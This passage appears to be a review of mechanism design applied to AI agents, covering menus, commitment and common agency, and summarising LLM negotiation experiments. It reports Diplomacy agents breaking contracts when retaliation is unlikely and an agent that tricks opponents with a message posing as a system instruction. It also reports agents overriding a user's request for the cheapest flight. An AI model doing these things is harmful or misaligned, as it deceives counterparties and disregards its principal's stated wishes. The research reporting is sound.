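$$c(a,x) \;\le\; c(a,b) + c(b,x) \quad \text{for all } a, b, x$$

so that a direct disguise never costs more than two smaller ones. Pam's costs violate this, since 30 is more than 10 + 10. Without payments, the condition is stricter: whenever *b* can pass for *x*, it must cost *a* at least as much to pass for *b* as for *x*. Checking particular cases is hard in general, although Kephart and Conitzer (2015), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, show that a computer can do it by brute force when there are few types.

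The same conditions apply to an agent whose training makes it reluctant to lie, if it weighs that reluctance against other goals. Whether they hold depends on how the reluctance varies with the size of the lie.

| Cost of a lie to the agent | With payments | Without payments |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every lie | Principle holds | Principle holds |
| Proportional to the size of the lie | Principle holds | Principle can fail |
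| Negligible for small lies, steep for large ones | Principle can fail | Principle can fail |

The last row may describe an agent that rounds figures in its client's favour but won't invent them. The designer's best protocol for such agents may be to ask for slightly more than is needed and let them exaggerate, as the marketplace did by asking for grade C.

Reports and menus also stop being equivalent when agents are reluctant to lie. Suppose a delivery slot is worth either $900 or $500 to a buyer, whose agent dislikes lying as much as losing $100. A seller that asks for the buyer's value can charge $600 if the answer is $900, and $500 otherwise. Lying would save only $100, so the agent gains nothing by it. If the seller instead posts a menu offering the same slot at $600 and at $500, the agent can take the lower price without lying, whatever the buyer's value. The buyer therefore does better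 if its agent chooses from menus and avoids answering questions about value.

### A designer that reacts to what it learns

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' model to repeated interactions, where an agent's behaviour today affects its permissions tomorrow. Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting, but it requires the designer to commit beforehand to how it will use everything it learns.

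Without that commitment, reporting truthfully can cost the buyer money. Suppose the buyer needs a delivery slot this month and next. Each slot is worth either $900 or $500 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the value is the same in both months. The seller has no costs and sets next month's price after hearing this month's report.

If the buyer reveals a value of $900, the seller charges it $900 next month, so it gains nothing from that sale. It would have gained $400 by claiming a value of $500. To get a truthful report, the seller must give the buyer that $400 this month, without giving $500 buyers a reason to claim a value of $900. The only way to do this is to offer this month's slot for $500 to buyers who report $900 and make everyone else wait until next month. The seller then earns $1,400 from a $900 buyer and $500 from a $500 buyer, or $950 on average.

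The seller is better off not learning what buyers would pay. It would earn $1,000 by charging everyone $500 in both months. Since it learns nothing from the first sale, it has no reason to raise the price to $900, which would succeed only half the time.

Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that a designer with limited commitment facing a single agent still needs to ask only for the agent's type, but must expect some false answers. In the example, buyers of both types can randomise their answers in the same way, so the seller learns nothing from them. Alternatively, a mediator can collect truthful reports and pass on only part of the information. Theorists can then assume honest reports to the mediator without missing any equilibrium outcome, provided the seller has no access to those reports.

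### A designer that can cheat unnoticed

A designer that has committed to rules may still break them when no one can tell. Suppose a seller runs a sealed second-price auction and receives bids of $900 and $700. The winner should pay $700. But if bidders see only their own bids, the seller can claim that the second bid was $890 and collect an extra $190.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) call a mechanism credible if the person running it never gains from a deviation that each participant could mistake for honest play. A first-price auction is credible, unlike a sealed second-price auction, because the winner knows what it bid and pays exactly that. But bidders in a first-price auction have reason to bid less than their values.

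An ascending auction can avoid both problems. The price rises until only one bidder is left, so bidders do best by staying in until the price reaches their true value. After the $700 bidder drops out, the seller could pretend someone else is still bidding and keep raising the price. But the seller doesn't know when the last bidder will quit, so it may lose the sale. Akbarpour and Li proved that with the right starting price, and under standard assumptions about bidders' values, this risk outweighs the possible gain.

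The direct version of this ascending auction is the sealed second-price auction. The two give the same result if the seller is honest, so they are interchangeable under the revelation principle. But replacing bids with reports gives the seller the information it needs to cheat.

### An answer that matches no type

Even a trustworthy designer may want to ask for something besides a type, because a direct mechanism can have a bad equilibrium alongside the truthful one. Whitmeyer constructs a case in which allowing one additional answer removes the bad equilibrium. The payoffs make this answer better than any lie, whatever the other participant does. Once nobody lies, telling the truth is better than giving the additional answer, so only truthful reporting remains. A direct mechanism can't include the additional answer because it only lets participants report types.

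Payments can achieve nearly the same result. Whitmeyer proved that with unrestricted payments, private values and independent types, a designer can approximate any mechanism's result as closely as desired with a direct mechanism in which honesty is the only equilibrium. The payments work like side bets on how often each report comes up. If everyone is honest, the bets are worth nothing on average. If some reports come up too often, someone can profit by betting against them, so that pattern can't be an equilibrium. Once the frequencies are right, each participant does best by telling the truth.

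### Several proposers and one chooser

Suppose a buyer's agent deals with two suppliers, each of which makes it an offer. Economists call this common agency because they call the parties making the offers principals. The theory also covers an AI agent that actually acts for two firms, each of which gives it a list of permitted actions.

Reporting a type to each supplier is no longer enough, because what the agent wants from one supplier depends on what the other offers. *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example in which this happens even though no one has private information. Each supplier has three possible contracts, which we call sharp, standard and spare. Each cell shows the payoffs of Supplier 1, Supplier 2 and the agent, in that order.

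| | Supplier 2: sharp | Supplier 2: standard | Supplier 2: spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1: sharp | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Supplier 1: standard | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Supplier 1: spare | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only one type of agent, a direct mechanism is a single offer. If Supplier 1 offers only the standard contract, Supplier 2 does best with the sharp one, which earns it 2 instead of 1, so two standard contracts aren't an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for both suppliers to offer the spare contract, in which case everyone gets zero.

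Now let each supplier offer a menu containing the standard and spare contracts. The agent takes the standard contract from both, and everyone gets 1. If Supplier 2 switched to sharp, the agent would take the spare contract from Supplier 1, because this would raise its payoff from 2 to 10. Supplier 2 would end up with −1, so it doesn't switch. The agent takes no spare contract in equilibrium, but without the spare contracts this outcome would not be an equilibrium. With only one proposer, spare options mattered only for buyers whom nobody had anticipated.

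Martimort and Stole describe two further difficulties. One supplier may want the agent to lie to the other. The agent may also coordinate the suppliers' contracts by randomising, which it can't do by reporting a fixed type.

Menus avoid these problems. Peters (1999, published 2001), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, and Martimort and Stole (published 2002) independently proved what is now called the menu theorem. It states that proposers can reach any equilibrium outcome of any mechanisms by offering only menus. As with the taxation principle, each proposer can replace its mechanism with a menu of everything the agent could get from it. If one proposer changes its offer, the agent can respond by choosing from the others' menus whatever it would have obtained by sending them messages. So a change that wouldn't have benefited the proposer under the original mechanisms doesn't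 benefit it under menus either.

Pavan and Calzolari (2010) point out in *Truthful Revelation Mechanisms for Simultaneous Common Agency Games* that the theorem doesn't identify which menus the proposers will offer. A proposer could ask the agent to report both its type and the other proposer's mechanism. But that mechanism may depend on a report about the first proposer's mechanism, and so on without end. Epstein and Peters proved that a language rich enough for such reports exists, but it's too complicated for most purposes.

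Pavan and Calzolari ask the agent only for its type and the contracts it is choosing elsewhere. In the example, Supplier 1 could give the standard contract to an agent that reports taking the standard contract from Supplier 2, and the spare contract to one that reports taking the sharp one. The agent has no reason to lie, and the good equilibrium is preserved. This method covers equilibria in which nobody randomises and the agent's choice from one supplier doesn't depend on offers it has turned down from the other. Pavan and Calzolari doubt that the remaining equilibria matter much in practice.

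### Truthful offers

Single offers are often enough when the proposers compete by offering money. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this kind of competition in 1986. Suppose two firms pay a shared agent to choose one of three depot sites, and the agent cares only about the payment. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Site | Worth to Firm A | Worth to Firm B | Firm A offers | Firm B offers |
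|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| South | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Bernheim and Whinston call offers like these truthful. Each firm offers what a site is worth to it minus a fixed gain, or nothing if that would be negative. Firm A keeps 3 and Firm B keeps 2. The agent receives 6 whichever site it chooses. If it breaks ties efficiently, it picks Middle, which has the highest total worth. Neither firm can do better with a different offer.

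"Truthful" has yet another meaning here. Firm A reveals that North is worth 3 more to it than Middle, but not how much either is worth.

Other offers can lead to a worse equilibrium. If Firm A offers 8 for North, Firm B offers 8 for South, and neither offers anything for Middle, the agent may choose North, for a total worth of 9 instead of 11. Neither firm can change this alone, because it would have to pay at least 8 for Middle, more than the site is worth to it. Bernheim and Whinston proved that a firm's best replies always include a truthful offer, and that an equilibrium in which all firms make truthful offers is efficient.

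### Splitting the problem up

Predicting menus more generally requires accounting for how each supplier's best menu depends on the other's. *Decomposing Common Agency* does this by turning the game into a set of ordinary problems with one proposer each.

For example, suppose one supplier sells machines and another sells maintenance, at $1,000 for a basic plan and $3,000 for a full one. A complex machine is worth $10,000 to the buyer with basic maintenance and $14,000 with full maintenance, so the buyer would choose the full plan and value the machine at $11,000 after paying for it. A simple machine is worth $9,000 with basic maintenance and $9,500 with full, so the buyer would choose the basic plan and value the machine at $8,000. The machine supplier can treat $11,000 and $8,000 as the buyer's values, repeat the calculation for every other type of buyer, and find its best menu in the usual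 way. The maintenance supplier does the same with the machine prices.

If each menu is the best reply to the other, the two form an equilibrium, provided that the agent can break ties in a way that suits both suppliers, which isn't always possible. The method works best when each supplier cares only about its own contract and the agent's type, and it misses equilibria that rely on contracts nobody takes. In one application, one proposer offers a few broad regimes and the other gives the agent full freedom within each. The paper compares this to a franchiser that allows a few store formats while franchisees adapt prices and products locally.

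Menus can also be unnecessary when firms compete. *Screening Under Competition* (Ho, 2026) considers firms that sell different versions of a good to a buyer who wants one unit and can deal with only one firm. The buyer's values for the versions are private and independent. If the density of these values doesn't fall too steeply, a single price is a firm's best reply to any menus its rivals post. This can fail when the density has two peaks. A monopolist selling one good needs no such condition, so single prices are harder to justify under competition, though they remain best when values are evenly spread.

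### Agents that read each other's code

Mechanisms that depend on each other lead to an endless chain of reports, but programs that can read each other may end it. Moshe Tennenholtz described games between such programs in 2004. The two firms from the section on delegation earn $100 each if neither rewards its manager for sales and $72 each if both do. Suppose each firm has a program choose its manager's contract, and both install one that rewards only profit if the other firm's program is identical, and otherwise rewards sales as well. A firm that installed anything else would earn at most $72, so both keep the program and earn $100. If the firms could only promise not to reward sales, either could earn $112.50 by breaking its promise while the other kept it.

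In 2026, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* applied this idea to two AI agents, Alice and Bob, that dispute a resource. Before they bargain, each can verifiably commit to limits on the program it will use. Each can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or take time to think and develop new abilities. Bargaining begins when each knows the other's final program. For example, Alice's program might demand the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

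Conditional commitments like this are more flexible than Schelling's signed final offers, but they can fail in the same way. If Alice's program accepts no less than 50% and Bob's no less than 70%, each falls back on its outside option, which may be open conflict. Closing a channel is risky for the same reason. If Alice can't yet commit to the program she wants, she may refuse to learn about Bob's commitments so that he gains nothing by locking in a high demand. But Bob may be doing the same, and both may have locked in high demands by the time they look.

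DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, or even that they have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. This makes the model more realistic for two systems that come from different developers and have never interacted, but it also means the model doesn't predict what each agent gets.

Verification can replace trust in whoever runs a protocol. If the seller of delivery slots can prove that its program ignores the buyer's answer this month when it sets next month's price, the buyer loses its reason to lie. If bidders can inspect the program that runs a second-price auction, the seller can't invent a second bid after seeing the first, though it might still enter a false bidder beforehand.

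Inspecting an agent's code helps much less in finding out what its principal wants. If the code contains the buyer's price limit, inspection reveals the figure the agent is supposed to protect. If the buyer supplies the limit separately, it can supply a false one, and a program that accurately reports its input will pass it on. DiGiovanni sets this problem aside by assuming there is no private information, and doesn't expect it to change which measures against AI conflict look most promising.

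Private information is the main obstacle to everyday trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already assumes that everyone can commit to the rules, so better commitments can't remove this obstacle. A buyer and a seller whose agents have read all of each other's code will still miss worthwhile deals unless they can also check what the item is worth to each of them.

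## Do AI agents make and choose offers as the theory predicts?

The equilibria in the earlier sections assume that each side works out its best offer or choice, and most also assume that everyone honours the result. Before most bargaining experiments used language models, DeepMind researchers studied both assumptions in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and can form alliances. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes two ways for their agents to negotiate. In one, Propose-Choose, they propose contracts and then choose among them. A contract limits the moves a player may make, for example by requiring the Red player to move a unit from Piedmont to Marseilles and forbidding it to move one from Ruhr to Burgundy. The agents simulated how the game might go under various contracts and used the Nash bargaining solution to identify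 good ones.

Agents that could make binding contracts beat agents that couldn't communicate. But agents that were free to break their contracts beat agents that kept theirs, and won overwhelmingly if they planned their moves on the assumption that the other side would keep its word. Cutting off contact with a contract breaker reduced its advantage, and actively working against it reduced the advantage further. Agents that learned to play against opponents that retaliated kept more than 99.7% of their contracts. They broke the rest late in the game, when the other side had little chance left to retaliate.

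The language-model experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly assume that both sides will keep an agreement, and test how well agents make and choose offers.

### A seller that doesn't know the demand

The closest test of the theory is *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, in which Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu had nine language models play a game whose equilibrium economists had largely worked out. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units and varies by about 10 around that average. Only the buyer knows which average applies, and the seller considers both equally likely. The two sides take turns proposing one contract at a time, for up to ten rounds. Each has a known patience, the share of its profit it keeps for each round of delay.

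The best order is 80 units for a high-demand buyer, with a surplus of $2,161, and 40 units for a low-demand buyer, with a surplus of $961. Because the seller can propose only one contract at a time, the menu that theory prescribes is spread over two rounds. Suppose both sides have a patience of 0.9 and the seller goes first. In equilibrium, it asks about $3,540 for 80 units. A high-demand buyer accepts and gains $1,023. Refusing and proposing its own price for 80 units would be worth no more to it after the delay, and refusing and posing as a low-demand buyer would get it only $670. A low-demand buyer would lose over $1,100 on the 80 units, so it refuses and offers $1,655 for 40, which the seller accepts. The buyer reveals its type by either accepting the large order now or proposing a small one later, much as it would by choosing from a menu.

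Liang and Xu gave the agents all the game's numbers and formulas, but not the strategy. They ran 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 that form the core of the study, each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

Sellers that opened these negotiations didn't follow the equilibrium. They proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the best order for a low-demand buyer (40 units) and for a high-demand buyer (80 units). Liang and Xu interpret this as a compromise between the two types, though a mix of offers for 40 and 80 units would produce the same average. An order of 60 units wastes about $366 of surplus with either type, because a low-demand buyer can't sell them all and a high-demand buyer runs out.

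Buyers that went first came much closer, with average requests of 77.8 units for high demand and 41.6 for low. Their task was easier because a buyer only has to calculate its own best order, while a seller has to work out how two different buyers would respond to the same offer.

### Good deals reached slowly

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the core negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, before accounting for delay. Nearly two thirds of the lost surplus came from poor contract terms. For instance, high-demand buyers received 74 units on average instead of 80.

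However, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The sellers' unhelpful opening offers can't fully explain this, because negotiations that buyers opened took just as long. In those, the agents often had the right quantity from the start but kept haggling over the price. After accounting for the losses from delay, they kept only 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium.

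That loss is partly an artefact of the game. Two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a real firm wouldn't lose a tenth of its profit in each round. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. When they removed discounting, the agents haggled even longer but realised about the same surplus.

| Models | Average rounds | Surplus before delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|
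| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The last column covers deals on which the buyer or the seller should have expected to lose money, although the prompts told agents to refuse such deals. Most of the mistakes were simple. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, and reasoned that it would make a small profit. The buyer was the side expected to lose in 109 of the 138 cases, probably because buyers have to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while sellers only have to compare the payment with their costs.

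In the baseline group, the rate was 36% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, but 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the three, only Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason step by step before answering, which may explain the difference, but the other two are also the oldest models in the study. Even flagships made some loss-making deals with unfamiliar opponents, including three when Qwen3-Max sold to another company's flagship. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the high baseline rates are mainly of historical interest to a firm choosing an agent now.

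### When to hide strong demand

Whether a high-demand buyer should pose as a low-demand one depends on its patience. When the buyer goes first and both sides have a patience of 0.9, the buyer gains $1,137 by ordering 80 units and only $745 by ordering 40 on a low-demand buyer's terms. If the buyer's patience is 0.4 instead, its position is so weak that it gains more by posing as a low-demand buyer ($390) than by revealing its high demand ($338). Low-demand buyers should then order about 38 units instead of 40, which costs them roughly $4 and removes the high-demand buyer's incentive to pose as one of them.

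Liang and Xu had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify the buyers' turns from their messages and private reasoning. Low-demand buyers signalled their true type in 65% of their turns on average, and high-demand buyers in 22%. Low-demand buyers posed as the other type in 1% of turns, and high-demand buyers in 14%. These labels are approximate, but the differences are in the predicted direction.

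Patience had the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts. High-demand buyers mimicked low-demand buyers in only 9% of turns when their patience was 0.4, and in 18% when both sides were patient. Low-demand buyers whom impatient buyers might mimic ordered 41 units on average instead of 38. The agents seem to recognize that hiding strong demand can be profitable, but not when it is.

### Patience, providers and prompts

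Patience should also decide most of the division of the surplus, because a side that can afford to wait needn't concede.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

The agents responded to patience but stayed much closer to an even split than the theory predicts. When the buyer's patience fell from 0.9 to 0.7, its share should have halved but hardly changed.

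How agents split the surplus depended a good deal on which company built them, a factor the theory leaves out. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 70% of the surplus on average with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. When both sides were Qwen3-Max, buyers got 91%. The pattern remained when Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the main cause.

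A model's share of the surplus against its own copy poorly predicts its share against other models. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself, but against the other flagships it got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, the best result in both roles. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, and its sales realised 92% to 94% of the possible surplus, compared with about 98% or more when either of the others sold. Like the biased agents discussed earlier, such an agent gives away part of the surplus that its principal wants to keep, without being told to.

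A principal can choose the patience that it writes into the prompt. Both agents in the game knew both figures, so overstating one's patience is a version of Schelling's visible commitment. Seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers when the prompt overstated a true patience of 0.7 as 0.9. But five of the nine did better as buyers when the prompt understated a true patience of 0.9, which is not what commitment theory would suggest. GPT-4o-mini gained $278 this way and GPT-5-mini $234.

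A prompt can therefore change how patiently an agent bargains, but a principal would have to test which figure suits its model and role. These gains may be somewhat overstated, since Liang and Xu chose the best setting using the same results they used to measure the gain. In a real negotiation, the other side would also need some reason to believe the figure.

### Haggling when there may be no deal

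In that game, a profitable deal always existed. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, tested the harder case in which the two sides must also find out whether to trade at all. Five models from 2025 bargained over 600 products: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, and a worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the products. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. They made binding offers separately from their messages, so it was clear what they had agreed to.

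The agents closed between 86% and 98% of the worthwhile deals, depending on the model and role, whereas equilibrium play in the earlier example of sealed offers closes 56%. The agents' higher rate is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which rules out very little here. For the Craigslist products, which make up most of the catalogue, the seller's minimum is between 60% and 90% of a reference price, and the buyer's maximum is between 40% and 210% of it. A fixed price at 90% of the reference would close 89% of the worthwhile deals and realise 98% of the surplus.

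The models differed in how much of the surplus they got. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its minimum, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them. It got 77% of the surplus and still closed 96% of worthwhile deals, the highest figures for any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. It conceded the fastest, got 24% of the surplus and closed only 86% of deals.

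Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's approach as price discrimination, in which the seller starts high and lowers the price to find out how much each buyer will pay. But a buyer that expects this should wait for the lower price, especially since the game had no penalty for delay. The approach works only if buyers accept before the price falls, and it did work better against weaker buyers, with o3 getting 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% against a copy of itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether models would use this approach on their own, because the prompt advised all of them to open aggressively and pace their concessions.

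Agents rarely agreed to a loss overall, but when no worthwhile deal existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Hard bargaining by one agent can thus lead the other to accept a deal it should have refused.

Ruthless tactics can also prevent deals that should have succeeded. MIT Sloan (2026) reports on a competition in which people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) compares the format to Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the prisoner's dilemma. One agent was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it gained little value. Warm agents consistently did better, though they weren't necessarily generous. One of the most successful, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build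 rapport and then use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

This fits o3's success if a hostile manner or a refusal to concede drives opponents away and a high opening price does not. Bergemann and colleagues' results give this some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the least of all sellers and closed the fewest deals, though it still closed 92%, only slightly fewer than the others. However, neither study separates the effect of tone from the effect of the terms offered. If the competition's agents turned down offers that were better than no deal, they behaved like the students who punished greedy shortlists in de Clippel and colleagues' experiment, and the theory was again wrong about the choosers' preferences.

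The competition also showed that an AI agent may be tricked into revealing private information. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list their offers from opening to final and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Some complied, and Inject+Voss did very well. The theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that a party's type stays private unless its own reports or choices reveal it.

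A proposer whose offers are almost always accepted may be asking for too little. In the earlier example where manufacturers' ideal shares peak at 25%, the supplier's best menu loses 19% of the manufacturers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with specialised agents that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The specialised agents got the most surplus by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected, while the language models traded more conservatively.

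### Choosers that favour the first option

In the theory, a chooser picks whatever is best for it, regardless of the order of the options. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors. These agents searched for businesses, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and received proposals that they could accept and pay for. When the search worked perfectly, the best models came close to the ideal outcome. But contrary to the theory, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

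Accepting the first good offer can be sensible when delay is harmful and later offers are unlikely to be better. Here, though, it gives businesses a reason to compete on speed instead of quality. It also returns the customer to the single-offer game, because an agent that ignores the other proposals gains nothing from having several businesses to choose from.

The order of options affects agents' choices even when all the options arrive together. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on a mock shopping site. Across versions of Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the agents made 77% of their choices from the top half of the list, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026). Telling them to ignore a product's position did little to reduce this bias.

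Models differ in how the order of products affects their choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano had a 90-point preference for the product listed first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to choose it. When the researchers matched the products more closely, order affected the choices of 13 of 17 models, and most of these favoured the product listed second.

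Results from October 2026 show weaker position bias on average. The agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. With two options, they would do this if they chose by position in about one trial in eight and by merit in the rest. The figure rose to about 65% when little else distinguished the products. When prices were equal and there were no other cues, every model chose the first product almost every time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models when they chose from a randomly ordered list of 48 titles. People showed more of it, perhaps because many didn't read to the end.

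When two options are equally good for an agent, the theory usually assumes it picks the one the proposer prefers. If the agent instead picks whichever is listed first, a proposer that controls the order can get the same result by listing its preferred option first, so the agent's behavior may seem harmless.

The harm comes from nearly equal options, which a skilled proposer creates on purpose. In the parts contract, the supplier can raise the price of fast delivery to $11,500 before an urgent buyer switches to the 10-day package. If the buyer's agent takes the first option whenever the options differ in value by less than $300, the supplier can list fast delivery first and charge almost $11,800. The agent still gets most choices right, but it gets this one wrong because the supplier designed the menu to exploit its bias toward the first option.

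### The missing test of menu length

None of these experiments measures how many options a proposer chooses to offer. Liang and Xu's sellers proposed one contract at a time, Bergemann and colleagues' sellers offered one price, and in the shopping studies the researchers drew up the lists. So the central prediction about menus, that a proposer should offer fewer options to a chooser that is more likely to agree with it, remains untested.

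The nearest evidence comes from a variation with an impatient buyer, in which Liang and Xu changed how likely the seller thought high demand was. As this probability rose from 30% to 50% and then 70%, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 44% to 40% and then 37%. Sellers should demand more when high demand is more likely, and the OpenAI and Google models did. Buyers using Qwen models kept around 70% at all three probabilities. But this evidence is about how much sellers demand, which can rise without any change in the number of options they offer.

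Researchers could test this directly with the negotiation over next year's orders, by letting the supplier's agent offer any set of shares and varying what it knows about the manufacturers. Under Kartik and colleagues' theory, if the distribution of ideal shares has a single peak, the menu should get shorter when that peak moves from 25% to 50%. A test with two types of manufacturer would be more revealing, because the supplier should switch from one option to two once the keener type is common enough. An agent that had only learned the rule that keen customers need fewer options would pass the first test but fail the second.

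The choosers in such a test should be simple programs that always pick the share closest to their ideal. If they were language models that tended to pick the first option, a supplier's agent might shorten its menu because of that tendency, regardless of its estimate of their preferences.

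## Do AI agents report their principals' preferences truthfully?

An AI agent has to learn its principal's preferences before it can report them truthfully. Liang and Xu's experiment did not test this step, because the prompt gave each agent its principal's exact costs and revenues. Real principals usually give their agents much less information.

### Five minutes about books

For *Project Swap*, Anthropic asked employees in six offices to bring a book they wanted to give away and to chat briefly with Claude about what they like to read. Each person's agent then pitched the book on an open trading floor and haggled with other agents for one its person would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs of books.

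Honest mistakes on this scale can do a lot of damage. Suppose two people each have a book and are equally likely to prefer their own or the other's. Their agents swap the books if each thinks its person would prefer the other book. If each agent independently judges correctly 61% of the time, only 37% of the swaps that would please both people go ahead (0.61 × 0.61). Of the swaps that do go ahead, 37% please both people, 48% leave one of them with a book they like less, and 15% disappoint both. A real market should do better, since an agent can choose among many books and probably makes most of its mistakes on pairs its person likes almost equally.

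Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. A strategyproof rule wouldn't have fixed this, because it only removes the incentive to misreport preferences.

### A weaker agent that nobody notices

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. *Project Deal*, the earlier market for personal belongings, had suggested the same.

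In that experiment, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, using the same interviews. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, instead. Employees exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, but didn't know which market was real until they completed a survey.

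People with Opus agents closed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12, though some of the gain may come from Opus agents finding better trading partners. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

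The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. The survey also showed them what they had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Still, if people can't reliably spot the weaker agent when they compare results side by side, they are unlikely to spot it when they see only one result.

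Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on how often it sold items, how much it got for them or how much it paid. Items from sellers who had asked for aggression sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices these sellers had given in their interviews. These sellers may have had better things to sell, or people may get higher prices by overstating their price to their own agent, as Dube's theory allows. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

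### Guessing what the client can afford

Longer interviews and access to a client's files would give an agent more information, but the agent may use it against the client's wishes. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance plans and PhD programmes from fixed lists of 200 options each. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Depending on the test, an agent could look up a user's profile, read the user's emails or see nothing about the user.

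When users made identical requests, eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents on average recommended flights costing $85 more to wealthy users and $51 less to poor ones.

Hiding part of the profile didn't reliably narrow the gaps. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked information about employment, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the financial details it could still see. Blocking the financial details removed most of the gap. Letting a model read fewer emails could also widen the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash's flight gap was $91 when it read all the emails and $175 when it could open only two, because it nearly always opened the two about money.

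A gap of this kind isn't necessarily a fault. If someone says only that they have a meeting in Chicago, the agent has to guess how much comfort they want, and their wealth is reasonable evidence that a good human assistant would also use. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap alone doesn't show whether users are worse off.

The case is much clearer when the user asks for the cheapest option, but some agents still acted on the wealth they had inferred. In one example, a user wanted the most affordable flight to Chicago. Without personal data, the agent recommended a $91 economy ticket. After finding three emails about finance, it recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

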